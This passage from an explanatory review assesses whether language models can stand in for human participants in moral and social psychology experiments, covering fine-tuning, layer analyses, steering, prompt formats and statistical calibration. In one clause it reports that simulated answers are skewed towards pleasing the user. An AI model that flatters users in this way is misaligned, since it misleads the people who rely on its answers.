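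| Model | Difference before fine-tuning | Difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The difference in people was 3.15, based on only 22 participants who rated 20 of the scenarios. Fine-tuning raised the effect from almost nothing to a clear difference in every model, and to nearly twice the human difference in the largest model.

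Fine-tuning may have created the intuition, or it may have taught the models to express one they had already learned from text. Raimondi and colleagues favour a version of the second view, in which fine-tuning amplifies a hidden asymmetry. The spread of the ratings supports this view. For the three base models in the main experiment, the average over 40 scenarios varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the individual ratings varied independently, their standard deviation must have been nearly 4 points, which is more than the 3.2 expected from picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random. The base models may have been producing numbers with little connection to the question, in which case their answers could not reveal any intuition.

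Raimondi and colleagues also compared the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next as it processes text. The activations for harmful and helpful scenarios differed in the fine-tuned models, mainly in the middle and later layers, but hardly differed in any layer of the base models.

To test whether these differences mattered, Raimondi and colleagues ran the same scenario through the base and fine-tuned versions of a model. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, then ran the remaining layers. At the most effective layer, this reduced the Knobe effect from 1.60 to 0 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. The altered models scored only about 1% lower on average on general tests.

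This is an intervention, so it is better evidence of a cause than the differences between layers. But swapping all the activations at one layer discards everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to that point, so it doesn't show that the effect arises in that layer. A difference of exactly zero could also mean that the altered model gave every scenario the same rating.

The Knobe effect is compatible with the Psych-201 results, because an average loss over hundreds of experiments leaves room for gains in some of them. It is less clear whether the effect supports the idea that post-training rewards one defensible answer. Condemning Bill is defensible, but so is the view that he intended neither kind of side effect because he was indifferent to both, and a model that took this view would show no Knobe effect. Unless someone specifies the defensible answer in advance, the explanation can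 fit either result.

### Conflict between a model's layers

A model may also process conflicting answers without this being visible in its final answer. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for such conflict in 18 base language models. Some of their questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, people asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield. Marseille is not a similarly tempting answer when people are asked for the capital of France.

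Hu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations at an earlier layer. This shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. At each layer they calculated the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so a negative value means the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

The table shows invented values for a model with five layers.

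| Question | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: Springfield or Chicago | 0.2 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| France: Paris or Marseille | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At layer 3, Chicago is about seven times as probable as Springfield, but by the last layer Springfield is 20 times as probable as Chicago. One measure, "change of mind", records how far the model moves from its strongest preference for the wrong answer, up to the point where the two answers are equally probable. It is 2 for Illinois and 0 for France. Another, "time to decision", is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead: 4 for Illinois and 1 for France.

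The model's reply depends only on the last layer, where the two questions have the same value. The replies alone therefore don't reveal the conflict, just as people can give matching answers to two questions even when one took them much longer. A model can also give the wrong answer without any conflict. GPT-2, the smallest model tested, preferred the tempting city at every layer. The largest, Llama-3.1 405B, preferred the right one throughout. Medium-sized models showed the clearest switches between the two cities from one layer to the next.

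Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but the change-of-mind measure did not show the expected difference for logic problems or for sentences that went against gender stereotypes. For most of the tasks, Hu and colleagues also had data on how people answered, such as response times, deleted letters and mouse movements. Measures taken across the model's layers often improved predictions of these data, even after accounting for the model's final probabilities.

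These results are correlational, because Hu and colleagues did not alter the early preference for Chicago to see what would change. The preference may reflect only how often "Chicago" appears near "Illinois". The logit lens can also be inaccurate for earlier layers, although a refined version gave similar results in the models where they could use it. Their questions have right answers, unlike most moral dilemmas. Still, the results make it less likely that models diverge from people because they lack internal competition between considerations. A model may register both considerations but resolve the conflict differently from people.

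### Models that claim to be conscious

Developers often train assistants to deny that they are conscious. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (July 2026), Kim, Street and colleagues tested whether this training also affects what models say about religion, values and happiness. They took the average difference between a model's activations for text that affirmed its consciousness and text that denied it, then added this difference to the activations while the model answered other questions. Sauter and Schirmer also used this method, called activation steering, to change models' sensitivity to context.

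Kim and colleagues steered three small models and compared their answers to 95 questions with people's answers in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Steering moved the models' answers closer to people's in all five areas tested. For example, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), the average answer on life after death rose from −0.73 to 0.53, compared with a human average of 0.61. Removing the activity associated with refusing harmful requests had a similar but smaller effect.

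The results look less humanlike when the questions are about which things have minds. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 10.

| Rated for having a mind | People | Models before steering | Models after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 6.95 |
| Other natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 6.82 |

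Before steering, the models' ratings closely matched people's for everything except animals. After steering, the models rated human beings at 7.11 and technology almost as high. Steering seems to have pushed most answers towards agreement and erased distinctions that people make. This would also bring the survey answers closer to people's on questions where most people say yes, such as whether there is life after death.

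The survey's measure of closeness to human answers adds to this doubt, because it heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to answers many people choose. Steering could have improved the scores partly by making the models less certain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that denying consciousness changes the other beliefs. Steering could bring the models' answers closer to people's without reversing whatever originally made them differ.

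### Comparing the causes

Each explanation has some support, but the quality of the evidence varies.

| Possible cause | Most direct test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text leaves out unstated reactions | Fine-tuning on human choices | Better predictions, including on some new tasks | The model may mostly learn how experiments run |
| Post-training rewards one defensible answer | Comparing a model before and after post-training | Worse predictions when the prompt contains earlier choices, better ones for many single decisions, and a stronger Knobe effect | Post-training changes many things at once |
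| Written reasoning favours rules | Turning reasoning on and off | Gambles closer to expected value | Mixed results on moral judgements |
| Models generalise from similar wording | Editing or masking the text | Too little change after small edits, and weak transfer to new experiments | Mostly small or older models |

Of the possible causes, post-training has the strongest evidence of affecting how well models match people, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it. Post-training can make the match better or worse, so it is better described as changing which human tendencies a model expresses than as removing human intuitions. Researchers can't make this comparison for the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

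Similar wording best explains why models failed on lightly edited scenarios, where they repeated their verdict on the original. It can't explain why models and people weigh the same facts differently in new cases, as they did when judging contestants who lifted a box. Models' tendency to favor rules when they reason in writing explains much of their divergence from people on gambles. It is a weaker explanation for moral dilemmas, where models also diverge when they answer immediately.

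The idea that text leaves out unstated reactions has had the least direct testing, because a direct test would require training models from scratch on different collections of text. The strong form of the idea looks doubtful, since base models predicted retaliation and bluffing better than assistants did, and GPT-4 blamed driverless cars more than human drivers without a stated reason. People evidently write enough about such reactions for models to learn many of them.

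None of these tests compares conflict items with matched controls, so they explain why models diverge from people in general, but not why competing intuitions should increase the divergence. Post-training could account for that increase only if it moved models' judgements further from people's when the cashier steals to pay for her brother's operation than when she steals to pay for a holiday. Psych-201 contains too few moral experiments to settle the question.

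## Using model responses in experiments and checking them

Researchers can use simulated participants without knowing why models diverge from people, but they need a way to find out where and by how much. Proposals for using model responses differ mainly in how much human data they require.

### Substitutes, pilots and supplements

The most ambitious proposal is to let models replace people in some studies. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate", because the researcher first shows that a model gives humanlike answers in one setting, then relies on it in a related setting without collecting human data. For example, one team found that models behave much like people in trust games and suggested using them to study human trust more broadly. Others hope to simulate people who are hard or impossible to recruit, such as political elites, small minorities and people who lived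 in the past.

Hullman and colleagues argue that such checks can't justify replacing people when the aim is to test a hypothesis. A model may do well in the first setting only because its training data included the scenarios. Its errors may also depend on what the researcher is studying. Suppose a model overestimates donations by $2 for supporters of one party and underestimates them by $2 for supporters of another. If the parties are the same size, the overall average is right, but the estimated difference between the parties is wrong by $4. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer simulation in which predictions that were right 90% of the time still led to a regression estimate that was off by about 30%.

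The same thing happens in an experiment if a model's errors differ between conditions. The claim about competing intuitions predicts such a difference when only one condition contains a conflict. A researcher could rule this out by collecting human answers in every condition, but then the model would replace little of the human data collection.

Using models to prepare a study is less risky. A researcher can try many designs on a model, test only the most promising ones on people, and use the human answers to decide whether the effect is real. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate". It can still waste effort, because many untested ideas produce small effects or none, and models often show effects that people don't. In one project that simulated social situations such as bargaining over a mug, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong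 were among the smaller ones. A pilot on a model can also lead a researcher to abandon a good design. For example, if the model gives too little weight to a relative's illness, stories about illness will look useless and the researcher won't test them on people.

A third approach, statistical calibration, uses a sample of human answers to correct a larger number of model answers to the same questions. It requires human data in every study, but possibly less of it.

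Some researchers doubt that model responses are evidence about people at all. In 2025, Schröder and colleagues advised psychologists not to use language models as participants. The same year, MJ Crockett and Lisa Messeri argued that the history and training data behind these tools fundamentally limit what they can reveal about people in general.

### Six objections and the case for simulation

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) accepts that models can complement human research as simulators but rejects the idea that they can replace participants. Lin attributes that idea to six fallacies. The table lists each fallacy with a reply that a supporter of simulation could make.

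| Fallacy | Lin's objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Token prediction as human intelligence | Predicting text is unlike thinking with a body, senses and a social life | A forecast can be accurate even if the forecaster doesn't think as people do |
| Average human | Models learn from biased text, and developers train them to outperform the average person | Researchers can measure the bias with a human sample |
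| Alignment as explanation | Matching answers do not show matching mental processes | Many uses need only the answers |
| Anthropomorphism | Treating a model as a person creates unrealistic expectations | Calling a model a "participant" does not change the data |
| Identity essentialization | Personas treat a group label as if it settled what members think | Interviews and earlier answers can take the place of labels |
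| Substitution | Researchers have to check model answers against human data | Some questions concern people whom nobody can recruit |

The replies about intelligence and explanation are good enough for a researcher who only wants forecasts, but not for one who wants to know how people reach a judgement, since different rules can produce the same answers. The reply about identity has some support from a study of about 1,000 people, described by Hullman and colleagues, in which digital twins built from long interviews predicted survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But an interview costs far more than the survey answer it is used to predict. The reply about substitution is the weakest, because researchers can't check the model against people they are unable to recruit.

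Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues make the opposing case in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They accept that simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups, are skewed towards pleasing the user, can look human for unhumanlike reasons and may be unreliable in new settings. They think these problems can be addressed, and recommend prompts with richer context and fine-tuning on social science data. They consider simulations already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies.

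There is less evidence that models generalise than this optimism suggests. Hullman and colleagues point out that only one of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed compared model and human predictions on new scenarios. Both sides nonetheless see a role for simulation alongside human research, and they differ mainly over how far better models and methods can extend that role.

### What better prompts can repair

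Some failures come from the way researchers ask the question. For *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans. Half of the scenarios came from the set that produced the 0.95 correlation. The others were rewritten versions that changed how much harm or help someone caused, how vulnerable the other person was, or whether the act was intentional.

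The researchers used several methods to get a distribution of answers from four models. They counted 500 repeated ratings of each scenario, asked the models directly what proportion of people would choose each rating, and asked them to estimate the average and standard deviation of people's ratings. They then used the estimated average and standard deviation to generate a bell-shaped distribution that stopped at the ends of the scale.

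The direct questions generally recovered the human distribution better than the repeated ratings, although the best format depended on the model. GPT-5 did well with proportions, while Qwen3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and did better with averages and standard deviations. Direct questions also did better on 36 survey questions about family life in 32 countries, where the best formats outperformed personas based on real respondents' demographic details. The models still identified only roughly where people disagree. GPT-5's estimated standard deviations correlated with the human ones at 0.53, and those of two older GPT models at 0.32 and 0.35.

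The models also did well on average ratings. For the rewritten scenarios, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95, and their errors were not significantly larger than on the originals. This supports the first half of the claim, about explicit features, because the rewritten scenarios were unlikely to be in the training data and most of the changes were obviously relevant to the judgement.

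Dillion and colleagues also dispute the poor results that Schröder and colleagues got by changing a word or two in scenarios. New participants found the edited scenarios, such as one about rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten", much more confusing than the originals. Models made larger errors where people were more confused. In the 30 pairs that Schröder and colleagues wrote, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the edited version. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for how much people's ratings varied reduced it to 0.44. The last figure was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so a gap may remain.

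People can understand why the cashier steals and still feel torn about it, so a conflict item need not be confusing. Dillion and colleagues found that models made larger errors on scenarios where people's ratings varied more, even after accounting for confusion. Imprecise human averages explain little of this. When the researchers split the human sample in half, the two averages for a scenario differed by only 0.23 points, while GPT-5's typical error was about 1 point. This is what we would expect if models do worse when considerations compete, but the study did not sort scenarios by conflict. A model that gives overly extreme ratings would also show this pattern, because scenarios that divide people tend to have averages near the middle of the scale.

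Asking a model for a standard deviation can widen its distribution of ratings without changing the average. Suppose people's ratings of the theft for the operation average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a model predicts the same standard deviation but an average of 5.5. Its simulated ratings will be spread correctly but centred 1.5 points too high. A bell-shaped distribution also can't show people splitting into two camps, although asking what proportion of people would give each rating can. And a separate distribution for each question doesn't show how answers to different questions are related, such as whether people who give higher ratings of greed also give higher ratings of wrongness.

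So far there is good evidence that better prompts correct the spread of a model's answers, but not that they correct how it weighs considerations. Researchers could test this by asking for proportions in both the holiday and operation versions of the cashier's story, then checking whether the predicted change in the average matches the human one. They should not rely on a model's confidence to identify its errors, because GPT-5's confidence in its ratings was unrelated to the size of its errors, and GPT-4o-mini tended to be more confident when its errors were larger.

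### Results that change with the model and prompt

Freedom to choose a prompt is also a problem, because researchers can defend many combinations of model, prompt and settings that give different results. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or amount of reasoning, how much information about each person the prompt included, and whether the questions were asked together or separately. The 85 real people had answered one questionnaire about whether the world is just and another about their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

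Among the human participants, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulated data, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 came closest, at 0.24, with detailed personas, separate questions and a temperature of 1. With only the temperature changed, the correlation was −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. Someone who tried a few combinations of settings and reported one could have found a positive relationship, a negative one or none.

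Chance explains some of the mismatch with people, because a correlation from so few participants is imprecise. When Cummins split the human sample in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulated correlations typically differed from the human one by a similar amount, 0.26. But chance can't explain most of the variation between combinations. Correlations from repeated samples of 85 people would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the standard deviation across combinations was 0.37 even among those with a temperature of zero.

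Results from a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues were similarly sensitive. They had used GPT-3 to reproduce the associations between Americans' backgrounds, attitudes and votes, and the strengths of the simulated associations correlated with the human ones at 0.72. Cummins repeated this with 66 combinations of newer models and prompts. Thirteen did not produce enough usable answers, in some cases because the model refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

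A researcher can choose the best combination using part of a human sample and test it on the rest, but this requires a large sample. In half of the sample of 85, the best combination gave a correlation between the questionnaires of 0.169, close to the 0.165 for people. In the other half, the correlation was −0.02 for the same combination and 0.36 for people. The method worked better for the political data from 500 people, where the best combination's agreement with people fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Success on one measure also did not reliably predict success on another, so a prompt that reproduces people's average ratings of the cashier may still fail to reproduce the interaction.

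### Known effects and changing opinions

Another way to check simulated participants is to see whether they show effects that psychologists have already confirmed in people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 published studies and tested 45 hypotheses from them on 10 models. Later human research supports every hypothesis, at least in its broader form, so if a model fails to show an effect, a fluke in the original study is a less likely explanation than it would be for an arbitrary published finding.

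Where people had shown an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Even when the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones. Liu and colleagues also estimated how often the human and simulated data supported the same conclusion. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.59, compared with 0.85 for an ideal replication with the original sample sizes. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might do better.

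Simulated participants exaggerated some human effects and failed to show others, so a single correction, such as halving every effect, would not fix both errors. In the original study of the Knobe effect, 82% of people called a harmful side effect intentional and 23% called a helpful one intentional. The typical figures for simulated participants were 95.7% and 0%, a wider gap. In a classic framing problem, simulated participants often chose the sure option whether the wording described gains or losses, so the human effect disappeared.

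Personal details did not reliably improve agreement either. Telling a model to answer as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15. Adding demographic details helped slightly on average. Also adding a life story made no further difference on average, because gains on some hypotheses offset losses on others.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, simulating how people change their minds. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, then asked again after the participants had read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models simulated each participant using the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and, in the main test, initial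 view.

When the prompt included the person's real initial view, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in one direction. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the initial view from the other details, all six gave final views that differed significantly from people's. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. These results partly fit the claim about explicit features, because models did better when the prompt stated the initial view, which mattered most. But people often kept their initial view, so knowing it makes the final one much easier for any method to predict.

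The models also changed their views more often than people did, but usually by less. Their rankings of which comments a participant would find convincing were almost unrelated to the real rankings. They also gave too many neutral answers, whereas models' moral ratings are often too extreme, so a bias measured on one kind of question may be reversed on another.

These errors could build up in simulations where models discuss a topic over many rounds. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift". Even if the simulated participants start with real people's opinions, each later round starts from opinions the model produced.

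### Correcting model answers with human ones

Statistical calibration measures a model's error instead of assuming that it is small. The researcher needs matched cases, in which a real person has answered a question and the model has predicted that person's answer. The simplest estimate of the human average is:

average model answer over many cases + average of (human answer − model answer) over the matched cases

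Suppose a model's ratings of the cashier's theft average 5.5 over 10,000 simulated participants. In 200 matched cases, people's ratings average 4.1 and the model's predictions for those same people average 5.4. People's ratings are therefore 1.3 lower on average, so the corrected estimate is 5.5 − 1.3, or 4.2. Hullman and colleagues explain that this kind of correction does not require the model to be accurate or unbiased. If the matched cases represent the others and the samples are reasonably large, the model's average error cancels out.

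The correction can nevertheless make an estimate less precise than the human data alone, because poor predictions add noise. A better version gives the model a weight, λ:

human average + λ × (model average over many cases − model average over the matched cases)

With λ at 1, this is the simple estimate, and with λ at 0 it does not use the model's answers. The best λ depends on r, the correlation between individual human answers and the model's predictions of them. If model answers are unlimited and the researcher uses the best λ, the variance of the estimate is the human-only variance multiplied by 1 − r². A sample of n people is then as informative as n/(1 − r²) people would be without the model. The table shows the equivalent sample sizes for 200 people. The last column assumes that human and model answers have the same spread.

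| Correlation r | Worth of 200 people with the best weight | Worth of 200 people with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 313 | 250 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 143 |
| 0.1 | 202 | 111 |

Here, r describes individual answers, so the item-level correlations of 0.95 in moral judgement are little help in estimating it. A model can predict that people condemn theft more than rudeness without predicting which people condemn a particular theft most. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 between Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies and individual people's answers. With that correlation, 200 people would give about as much precision as 217 would without the model.

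Gains in practice have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In two social surveys with 100 human answers, the gain was at most 14%. Both results are roughly what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.35.

Better models may raise the correlation, but only up to a limit, because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. If the two answers correlate at 0.6 across people, even a model that knew everyone's stable opinion could reach an r² of only 0.6. With that model's predictions, 200 people would be as informative as 500. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's error would be just as happy using those data alone. For many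 small experiments, the researcher probably would be.

### Applying a correction to conflict items

The method works only if the matched cases come from the same population as the cases that only the model answers. A correction based on scenarios that an explicit feature settles may therefore fail on conflict items. In an invented example, people give the theft of 2,000 euros an average rating of 6 when the cashier wants a holiday and 4 when her brother needs an operation. A model gives 6.3 and 5.5, so subtracting its 0.3-point error on the first case would still leave its rating of the second 1.2 points too high.

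A researcher who has human data only for the holiday version finds that the model's average is 0.3 points too high. Subtracting 0.3 from the model's average for the operation version gives 5.2, which is still 1.2 points above the human average. Collecting more model answers would make the problem worse, because it would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Mixing the two versions does not solve the problem if the researcher calculates a single correction. The model's average error over both versions is 0.9 points. Subtracting that from each version's rating gives 5.4 and 4.6, so the brother's illness still appears to lower the rating by 0.8 points instead of 2. Any correction that is the same in both versions cancels out when the researcher compares them. To estimate an effect, the researcher has to measure the model's error separately in each condition.

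For a study with many scenarios, Hullman and colleagues recommend defining the full set in advance and randomly choosing which ones people will judge. If a researcher instead gives people the clear cases and leaves the difficult ones to the model, the human sample will contain no information about the model's errors on the difficult cases, which matter most.

### A plan for the cashier experiment

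To test whether the brother's illness makes the stolen sum matter less, a researcher could have each participant rate one of the four versions of the cashier's story. All four versions need human participants. Using a model for the holiday versions would halve the human sample, but any error in the model's estimate of how much the sum matters in those versions would carry over into the estimated interaction.

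A model is most useful before the experiment. It can flag unclear wording, since GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's actual ratings. Simulated answers can also help the researcher compare descriptions of the illness and test the analysis code. A small group of people should then read the final versions and explain them in their own words. If the model shows no interaction, that is not a reason to cancel the study, because the model may be wrong about the interaction.

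The model's predicted effect is also a poor basis for choosing the sample size. Suppose it predicts that the larger sum will raise ratings by 2 points in the holiday versions and by 1 point in the operation versions, an interaction of 1 point. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, you need about 71 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting this interaction at the usual 5% threshold. If the true interaction is half as large, you need about 283 per version, or 1,132 in total. The larger sample is safer because GPT-4's predicted effects in survey experiments were about twice the real ones.

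Calibration could slightly reduce the number of participants needed. The researcher would ask participants about their backgrounds, have the model predict each person's rating of the version they read, and calculate a separate correction for each version. Everyone in a group reads the same text, so the model's predictions within a group can differ only because of participants' backgrounds. If the correlation between predicted and actual ratings is 0.3 within each version, the experiment needs about 1,032 people instead of 1,132. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the sample by only about eight people, which hardly justifies the extra work.

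Before collecting the main data, the researcher should register one model, one prompt and one set of settings, along with any alternatives. The prompt should ask how a participant would rate the theft, since asking for the model's own verdict can give a different answer. The published report should include:

- the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the dates of the queries
- every combination the researcher tried, including those that gave unwelcome results
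- the number of refusals and unusable answers in each version, and how the analysis treated them
- the human and model averages and distributions for all four versions, with the interaction in each group
- the result from human data alone beside any calibrated result, with the correlation between individual human and model answers in each version.

The report should also give the model's error separately for the holiday and operation versions. Similar errors would count against the claim about competing intuitions, even if both were large.
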